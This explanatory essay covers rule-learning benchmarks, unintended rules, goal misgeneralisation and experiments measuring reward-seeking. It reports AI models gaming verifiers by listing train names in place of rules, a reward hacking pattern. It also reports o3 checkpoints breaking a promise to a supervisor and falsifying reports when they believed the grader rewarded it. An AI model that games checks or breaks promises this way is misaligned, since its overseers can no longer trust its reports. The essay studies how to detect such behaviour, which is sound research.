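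For comparison, Batzoglou also gave the models the original prompt up to six times, without feedback or repairs, and kept the best answer.

| Model | Fits, repeated prompt | Fits, with search | Right in all held-out worlds, repeated prompt | Right in all held-out worlds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
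| Grok 4.5 | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |

With the search, GPT-5.6 Sol fitted 57 of the 64 problems, but only 21 of its formulas were right in every held-out world. Claude Fable 5 fitted 48 and got 17 right in every held-out world. The search let GPT-5.6 Terra fit 16 more problems, but only three more of its formulas were right in every held-out world. Grok 4.5 fitted nine more, while its number right in every held-out world fell from 16 to 12, although a change of four in 64 could easily be chance.

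We should expect this from a search that selects formulas mainly by fit, because the more formulas a system tries, the more likely it is to find one that fits by accident.

The results of two symbolic solvers depended heavily on which formulas they searched. Both use Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, and neither involves a language model. One searches a general family of formulas with up to two quantifiers, while the other starts with compact patterns that are common among the reference formulas. On a larger set of 300 problems, the general solver found a formula that fit the examples in 41.3% of problems and was right in all held-out worlds in 14.0%. The specialised solver fit the examples in 59.7% and was right in all held-out worlds in 54.3%.

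The specialised solver found a fitting formula for only 18 of the 64 hard problems, but 16 of those formulas were right in every held-out world. A fit from this solver is therefore much stronger evidence than one from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is because the solver has a bias that suits the benchmark's targets, which its designer knew in advance. Someone looking for an unknown rule would seldom have that advantage.

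### Does length cause the failure or only signal it?

Equivalent formulas make the same predictions, so extra symbols alone don't make a formula wrong. In one of Batzoglou's examples, a formula is true of x if x reaches an object with P in two S-steps or reaches an object with Q in two S-steps. The program merged the two halves into "x reaches an object with P or Q in two S-steps", which cut the formula from 29 nodes to 17. Both versions were right in all the held-out worlds.

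The shortening program can also change what a formula means, because it only has to preserve the labels in the given worlds. Occasionally this turns a formula that only fits those worlds into what looks like the target. One formula shrank from 762 nodes to 16 and went from being right in none of its five held-out worlds to being right in all five.

Such cases are rare. On the hard problems, the program shortened 46% of the fitting formulas, which reduced the average length of all fitting formulas from 128 nodes to 98. But the share of problems with a formula that was correct in every held-out world rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%.

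What matters is whether the formula gets down to the length of the reference. For the models whose formulas Batzoglou could trace step by step, the results on the hard problems were:

| Length of the fitting formula | Formulas | Right in every held-out world |
|---|---|---|
| No longer than the reference | 85 | 100% |
| 1 to 25 nodes longer | 23 | 8.7% |
| More than 25 nodes longer | 115 | 1.7% |

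Batzoglou also compared pairs of formulas that fit the examples and came from the same model on the same problem. When both were longer than the reference, the shorter one was right in slightly fewer held-out worlds, by 3.3 percentage points on the hard problems and 1.5 points on the larger set. Both differences could be due to chance. Going from a 300-node formula to a 200-node one seems to replace one set of special cases with another.

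So length is mainly a symptom of not finding the pattern. A fitting formula tends to be long because the system is patching individual cases instead, and those patches fail in new worlds. This is an interpretation of observational data, since no experiment varied a formula's length while holding its meaning in new worlds fixed. The equivalence argument shows that such a change in length could not change the predictions.

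Outside a benchmark, a user doesn't know the length of the reference formula, but can compare the length of the model's formula with the space needed to list the labels it explains. Ten worlds of ten objects have 100 labels, which take 100 bits to list. At four bits a symbol, as in the previous section, a 15-node formula takes 60 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitting formulas averaged 197 nodes even after shortening, or nearly 800 bits. A formula that takes eight times as much space as the labels does not compress them, and its fit is no reason to trust it on new examples.

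### Rules for exceptions

A related benchmark shows that short formulas can also do well in new worlds for reasons unrelated to finding a target. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives models a general rule with exceptions, such as "anything that bears R to an object with P has Q, unless it is abnormal". The model must write a formula for "abnormal" that makes the rule true in every world, preferably with few abnormal objects. The worlds have no labels, and the generator plants its own formula only for comparison. Models sometimes find a formula with fewer exceptions.

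GPT-5.4 came closest to the smallest possible number of exceptions, with an average excess of 0.42 per world. Its valid formulas were by far the longest, at 66 nodes on average. GPT-5.4's formulas made the rule true in all the given worlds on 85.2% of problems, but in all the held-out worlds on only 24.8%. Grok 4.1 Fast used formulas of about 11 nodes, and its corresponding rates were 95.2% and 82.2%. On problems that several models had solved, formulas no longer than the planted one stayed valid in new worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer formulas.

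These figures resemble those from INDUCTION, but part of the explanation is different. Grok 4.1 Fast marked 1.51 unnecessary exceptions per world, more than three times as many as GPT-5.4. An object marked as abnormal can no longer violate the rule, so a formula that marks every object as abnormal is always valid, and a short, broad formula can be valid without identifying the right exceptions.

### What the new worlds have in common with the old

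A formula that is entirely correct on 90% of worlds has a 59% chance of passing five held-out worlds, so a perfect held-out score does not prove that the formula is the target rule. Testing on more worlds would reduce this problem, but it can only reveal differences between the formula and the target that appear in worlds the generator can produce.

Batzoglou describes fully observed worlds in which every object bears each relation to exactly two objects. In such worlds, "everything x bears S to has Q" is true of the same objects as "x bears S to something, and everything x bears S to has Q". The two formulas differ only on an object that bears S to nothing, which satisfies the first but not the second. Checking more held-out worlds of this kind therefore cannot distinguish them.

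The worlds are also small, which makes case-splitting easier than it would be with thousands of objects. On 2.7% of the fully observed problems, Grok 4 found a fitting formula shorter than the reference, so the reference is not always the simplest answer. The reference is the target in the sense that it produced the labels, but a learner that returned the shortest fit would sometimes have good reason to give a different answer.

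### When the sample determines the target

A model can fit an INDUCTION problem with the wrong formula because the worlds do not single out the reference. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets problems in which the information given is enough to determine the intended rules. The model sees strings before and after a transformation and has to write the rules that produce the change. The prompt states the alphabet, the type of transformation and how many letters can matter at a time.

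Suppose the alphabet is a and b, and the output for each letter depends only on that letter and the one before it in the input. The target is "a becomes b when it comes after b". Six examples are enough:

| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

These examples include each letter at the start of a string and after each possible preceding letter, so they fix the output for strings of any length. For example, baa must become bba, because the last a follows an a in the input. If up to k letters can matter, the strings of up to k letters are enough to fix the output. In the other two types of transformation, the output depends on nearby letters of the output instead of the input, and Hua and colleagues again include enough examples to determine the target.

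An answer that reproduces all the examples and respects the stated limit on letters is therefore equivalent to the target, so a model that gives a wrong answer has failed to use the information it was given.

Hua and colleagues tested six models on ten transformations of each of three types, in one of the harder settings, with four letters, a limit of k = 4 and three rules to find. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote rules that reproduced all the examples for one transformation in each of two types and three in the other, and the other five models did so for none. o3-mini found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, but a single missing or mistaken rule usually makes at least one example come out wrong. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

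When Hua and colleagues supplied four or five times the minimum number of different examples, the share of answers that reproduced every example fell almost to zero. Lengthening the prompt by repeating the minimum set did much less harm. A new correct example can only rule out wrong answers, so a learner that searched the stated class systematically would do no worse with more examples. Fast algorithms with this property exist for all three types of transformation, so the difficulty lay in how the models used the examples.

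## Can a system pass a test while using a different rule?

An answer to an INDUCTION problem is a formula, so a program can check it on new worlds. Many other tests ask only for the right response to a new case, and different rules can produce the same response. A tester can learn more about the rule behind a correct response by asking the solver to state it.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a 2023 set of 160 puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has three of these test grids, which makes 480 in total. In the terms used so far, a pair of grids is an instance, and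 it is positive if the second grid is the correct transformation of the first.

The researchers tested three AI models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the puzzles both as images and as text, with a digit for each colour, and had to return a rule in words as well as a grid. It could also run Python code. For comparison, the researchers had rules and grids that people produced for the 2023 study. Judges compared every rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind and sorted it into one of three categories:

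- *intended*, if it captures the designers' idea;
- *unintended*, if it fits the demonstrations in some other way;
- *wrong*, if it does not fit the demonstrations.

### One picture, three rules

One ConceptARC puzzle depends on which shape is at the bottom of a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule about density instead. The rule divides the number of cells of each colour by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses them, then picks the colour with the lowest result. This works when the bottom shape is partly hidden, because the hidden part leaves a gap in its rectangle.

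A simplified grid shows how such rules can give the same answer. Here 1 stands for blue and 2 for red, and a small blue square lies on a larger red one.

```
2 2 2 2
2 2 2 2
2 2 1 1
2 2 1 1
```

Red fills 12 of the 16 cells in its rectangle, a density of 75%, and blue fills all four of its own. Choosing the colour at the bottom, the colour with the lowest density or the colour with the most filled cells gives the same answer, red. Two other grids distinguish the three rules.

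| Grid | Shape at the bottom | Lowest density | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue square on a red square | red | red | red |
| Small red square on a blue square | blue | blue | red |
| Blue cross on a red square | red | blue | red |

In the last grid, a five-cell cross fills only 56% of its three-by-three rectangle, while 20 of the 25 cells in a red square, or 80%, are still visible. No number of demonstrations like the first grid would rule out either rival rule. In the real puzzle, the density rule would also have given the right answer on the other test grids.

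Some rules also used the arbitrary digits that represent colours. For a puzzle about "above and below", o3 gave a rule that depends on which colour has the larger digit. The out-of-place colour happened to have the larger digit in both demonstrations. In another puzzle, o3 described a separate case for each demonstration, much like the long formulas that models wrote for INDUCTION.

The intended rule also relies on depth, which the digits in the grid do not record. The same cells could show a red L-shape beside a blue square. People see a stack because they assume that a partly hidden shape continues behind the one in front.

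### Right answers with unintended rules

Given the tasks as text, o3 got 75.6% of the test grids right, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

| Correct grids from | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
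| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The figure for people is less certain than the one for o3, because the judges could not classify 18.8% of the human rules, which were unclear or did not answer the question. If we leave these out, the share of unintended and wrong rules rises from about 7% to 9%. If they all came from people using an unintended or wrong rule, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points. The 2023 study also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong.

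Sorting the rules takes judgement, so four judges independently classified the same 192 rules to measure consistency. Pairs of judges agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. Disagreement on 15% of rules makes the exact shares uncertain, but it would produce the gap between o3 and people only if the judges were stricter with the models' rules than with the human ones.

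The people also saw images, whereas the models in the table read digits, which may encourage rules about digits. Nobody has tested people on the text version. However, the share of o3's correct grids that came with unintended or wrong rules was no lower with images, at 30%. This does not fully rule out an effect of the digits, because o3 could use Python to turn an image into numbers.

A model may state one rule and use another to produce its grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether the stated rule matched the grid. In the text version, it did for 98.1% of o3's answers, excluding missing or unclear ones. A match is some evidence that the model followed its stated rule, but it is weak evidence when other rules produce the same grid, as all three do for the small blue square on the red one.

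A model's rule for the same puzzle can also change between runs, so one answer doesn't show how the model always solves it. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the text grids, without Python. The share of rules in each category hardly changed between runs, but a model's rule for a particular grid stayed in the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

### More intended rules than correct grids

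When the puzzles were presented as images, the models did much worse on the grids, and their rules were better than their answers suggested. The next table gives shares of all 480 test grids. The shares of intended rules in the text version are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
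| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Scoring only the grids overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule when tasks were given as text, and understates it when they were given as images. Even with text, Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a correct grid, partly because the scoring rejected grids in the wrong format. Accepting those grids would raise its grid accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%.

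Much of the difficulty with images came from reading and drawing the grids. The judges found perceptual mistakes, such as the wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model that miscounts the columns fails the test even if it has the right rule, and it is also possible to pass with an unintended rule.

The digits also seem to matter. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the harder test on which ConceptARC is based. When they replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged, the model's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They conclude that the model has adapted too closely to the usual digits. It may have been using rules about numbers, or it may have been better at reading grids of digits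 than grids of symbols. The experiment doesn't show which, because the model had to solve each re-encoded puzzle from scratch.

### Trains and lists of labels

If the answer is a formal rule, a tester can change the names after the model has answered. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used this to test whether models had stated a general rule or only listed the labels.

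Their puzzles come from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues based on a classic machine learning problem (*SLR*, 2025). Some trains are eastbound and the others westbound, and the learner has to find what the eastbound ones have in common. A generator picks a hidden rule, then creates random trains and labels them by the rule until it has equal numbers of each kind. The prompt gives the model the facts about every train, such as the colour and length of each car, and asks for the shortest rule in the programming language Prolog that separates the two groups.

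The benchmark has 20 levels, from two trains and a one-condition rule to 32 trains and a five-condition rule. The judging program uses a *labels-only check*, which accepts any rule that labels every train in the puzzle correctly. It does not compare the answer with the hidden rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

In the simplest case, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A general rule would be

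eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and", so train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. But the single line

eastbound(train0).

also gives both trains the right label, because Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. It covers only the positive examples, so it classifies every new train as westbound.

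Some models answered in this way. On one puzzle, GPT-5 mini listed ten eastbound trains by name. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looks like a rule, that a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars. But each car belongs to only one train, so naming a car amounts to naming its train.

Helff and colleagues consider this second kind more worrying and suggest that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. But the prompt asks for an answer in the form of a rule, so the model may only have been following the format.

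### Checking the same answer under new names

The test renames every train and car in a copy of the puzzle but keeps their colours, lengths and other attributes. The program then checks the model's original answer on this copy, which the model does not see.

If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names too, possible answers fare as follows.

| A train is eastbound if… | Original names | New names |
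|---|---|---|
| it has a red car | passes | passes |
| it has no blue car | passes | passes |
| it is train0 | passes | fails |
| it has the car called car0 | passes | fails |

The two puzzles are identical except for the names, so a rule that mentions only properties and relations must pass both checks or fail both. An answer that passes only the original check depends on particular names.

Passing under the new names shows much less. "It has a red car" and "it has no blue car" both pass, although they disagree about a train with one red and one blue car. A case-by-case rule also passes if it describes each eastbound train by its properties instead of its name, as the complete descriptions of objects in small worlds do. So the counts below are a lower limit on how often a model fitted the labels without finding the hidden rule.

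Each model tried 250 puzzles in each of four groups. For each model, the table gives the number of answers that passed only under the original names and the share of hard puzzles it solved under the new names.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved under new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
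| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounts for nearly three quarters of the 500 cases. On the hard puzzles, it would score about 77% under a labels-only check, well above GPT-5's 50%, but it found a rule that still worked after the renaming in only 3%. It scores 2% on hard puzzles on the leaderboard that Helff and colleagues published with the benchmark, so such answers don't seem to have inflated its official score.

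Shortcut answers were more common on harder puzzles and with more effort. When GPT-5 mini could think for longer, its number of shortcut answers rose from 0 to 32 and then to 83. It also solved many more hard puzzles properly, so the extra effort did not produce only shortcuts.

### Training with each check

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes those that pass more likely. If the check accepts a list of labels, training can reinforce writing such lists. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

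All the models that produced shortcuts were trained this way, though this is presumed for GPT-5, whose training details OpenAI does not publish. Eight models that were not trained this way, or presumably were not, produced no shortcuts. They include GPT-4o and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3.

But reward training does not always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had reward training and produced no shortcuts at either size, and GPT-5 mini produced none at low effort. OLMo-3.1, which had more reward training, produced 13 in 1,000 puzzles. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that longer training brings out the behaviour, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models and the number is small.

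Comparing different models cannot isolate the cause, because they differ in many ways. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench puzzles, starting from a version that had not yet had reward training. The runs differed only in the check that determined the reward. One copy earned reward for passing under the original names, and the other for passing under new names. In both runs, the researchers recorded the reward each check would have given, up to 10 points.

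- **Labels-only check.** The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score under the original names kept rising while the score under new names levelled off. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart.
- **Renaming check.** The two scores stayed together throughout.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between finished models, because it shows that a labels-only reward can produce the behaviour and that changing the check can prevent it. It does not show that OpenAI used such a reward, and the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle. The second run does not show that the model learned the hidden rules, since any rule that avoids names would have earned the same reward.

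### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

A rule that fits every demonstration meets every condition the demonstrations impose, so it seems unfair to call it a mistake just because the designer had another rule in mind. Beger and colleagues partly agree. Their full name for the middle category is "correct-unintended", and they note that patterns people would not think of can be useful, for instance in protein sequence data.

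The usual reply is that solvers have information beyond the demonstrations. ConceptARC follows the format of the ARC tests, whose designers state what knowledge they assume. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call it Core Knowledge and give objects, basic topology and elementary arithmetic as examples. Children typically acquire these ideas before the age of four. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, limiting the puzzles to such knowledge helps to separate a solver's ability to generalise from its prior knowledge of particular subjects.

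On this view, the designers have supplied an inductive bias along with the examples, and a solver should use both. Elementary arithmetic is on the list, so a solver may count objects or compare their sizes. But the bias counts against rules about the digits, because each digit is only a name for a colour, and renumbering the colours leaves the puzzle unchanged. A rule that picks the largest digit and a rule that mentions train0 both fail because they depend on arbitrary names.

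Unintended rules also do worse on the test grids. Counts calculated from the published percentages show how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid in the text version.

| Model | Correct grid with an intended rule | Correct grid with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

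Some of this difference may arise because models resort to unintended rules on harder puzzles, where the grid is also harder to produce. Still, many of these rules clearly differ from the intended rule in more than wording. A defender of the rival rules could answer that the designers' rule determines which test grid is correct, so failing the test shows only that a rule differs from the intended one, not that the solver had reason to reject it.

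So the reply works only to the extent that we can use the stated assumptions to choose between the rules. They don't exclude the density rule, which uses only shapes, areas and simple arithmetic. A person would probably still prefer the stacking rule, but that preference doesn't follow from a list of permitted ideas. The solver also may not know the assumptions. In the image version of ConceptARC, the solver learns from the prompt that a single rule describes the transformations, but not that the rule should be one people find natural.

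Some puzzles are also ambiguous. ARC allows two attempts at each test grid, and the designers of ARC-AGI-2 have said that some puzzles need both because more than one answer is reasonable. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% and corrected them.

A list of the eastbound trains' names is harder to defend, because the SLR-Bench prompt calls for a short rule about the trains' properties. The list also predicts poorly, since it classifies every new train as westbound. But if the only examples are an eastbound train with a red car and a westbound train with a blue car, "has no blue car" is as reasonable an answer as "has a red car", whichever rule the generator used.

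## What if the rule is never stated but only built into a trained network?

Someone who solves the train puzzles writes down a rule that anyone can read. Most trained networks give only outputs, such as a label for an image or the next move in a game. A network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its output for every possible input, so it has a rule. But nobody can work out that rule by reading millions of weights, so we have to infer it from the network's behaviour or internal activity.

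The training data do not determine the rule either, because many settings of the weights give the right outputs on the same examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data.

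One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 fit. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% for the first pair and about 30% for the second.

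### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. The researchers compared the copies on ordinary test photographs and on *stress tests*, which alter the images or show objects in unusual settings.

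| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much among the copies on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those with unusual settings.

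The variation matters more here than the low averages, because a network can also fail when the training data favour a shortcut. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis, so we would expect any well-trained network to use it. But when networks with identical training diverge, the data fit more than one rule, and which rule each network learns depends on chance.

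D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with language when they trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on stereotypes much more than others.

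### Reaching the coin or the end of the level

Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding its actions, can also leave more than one rule that fits the training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a video game called CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so following either "reach the coin" or "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward.

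The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained network still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a network keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. If the network had got stuck instead, that would have been a failure of skill.

In training, the coin also stood next to the end wall, so "go to the wall" was a third possible rule. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

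In a maze version, they rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward doesn't make either choice wrong, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

It helps to include training examples that separate the rules. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for a network to go to them wherever they were placed. But as with Batzoglou's worlds, this works only against rival rules that the designer has thought of.

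In a later method, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a network kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, with no information about reward, and it went for the coin. These levels can show that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one earns the reward, so the method must add its own bias to choose between them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 new environments, and they identify salient features as an important influence on what networks do in the new environments.

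### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

A language model's *grader* is the automated process that scores its answers in training. If the grader rewards what users want, the rules "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" both fit the training record. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by hard-coding the answers to its tests. The model solves the task properly, as its designers intended, but it does so because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it cheating, which is not the reason they intended.

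More varied training separates these rules less easily than it separated the coin from the end of the level, because the grader also decides the reward in every new environment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

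Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be unreliable, because a model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. The researchers therefore trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. These described what various parties prefer but left out how AI models respond, so that a model could not just copy a described response.

The preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the proportion of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

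gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users comprehensions)

Three hypothetical models show how it works.

| Model | First copy uses comprehensions | Second copy uses comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Ignores both | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The two parties' preferences must conflict. When Højmark and colleagues taught models only one party's preference in early trials, the models inferred that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned that EU law required a certain style, and it adopted that style because it inferred that the leadership must endorse the law.

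To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. The result suggests that the method is safer for comparing versions of a model than for deciding which party a single model follows.

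### What the experiment found in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whichever party opposed it. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Gaps between the other parties changed less, which is evidence against the grader's gap having grown simply because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

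A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
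| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents made it less honest. Their main effect was that it nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its behavior depended similarly on the grader in a test about falsifying reports.

This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, at least in these tests, but it doesn't show why. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified, and either motive would produce the same gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

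The finding may not hold for all models trained this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect.

### Which rules training makes more common

Training can also strengthen behaviour that its reward does not target, if it tends to appear in high-scoring answers. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success. Their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models.

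*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage Ā, which measures how far their reward is above the group's average. Each batch of training then increases the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by

κη · π · Ā

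where κη is a constant of the training method. Now suppose two rules have the same advantage, but one lies behind 30% of attempts and the other behind 3%. The first gains ten times as much per batch. So even when the reward cannot distinguish two rules, training can amplify the one that was more common at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes a related point: because rewards usually ignore a network's internal reasoning, its starting state may decide which reasoning ends up behind a behaviour.

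*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, a more varied mix of training tasks favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

For example, suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts, and a different trick works for each type of task. If all the attempts involve one type, its trick can earn reward 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 types, each trick can earn reward only ten times, but reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, can still earn it 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* finds a similar effect in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even when it is rare at first.

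Variety therefore weeds out narrow rules such as "move right", but not "do what the grader rewards". By the same reasoning, it should also favour "do what the user wants" over narrow rules. It favours the grader rule over the user rule only where the two conflict, or where it is easier to work out what the grader rewards than what the user wants.

### Looking inside the network

A model's internal activity can reveal information that the model uses but that does not appear in its output. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off this activity. Højmark and colleagues describe results that Anthropic published in 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit their grading, and this difference grew during training.

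A probe may pick up information that has no effect on the output. Anthropic therefore also used *steering*, which changes a network's activity directly. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation did affect the output.

Even this evidence does not identify the rule. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues classify such findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model could take the grader into account and still side with users when the two conflict. The representation might also stand for something broader, such as "what counts as a good answer", which would usually match the grader's judgement in training.

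Different parts of a network can also suggest different rules. The CoinRun network had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the rule was "go to the wall", but the actor's moves took the agent straight through it.

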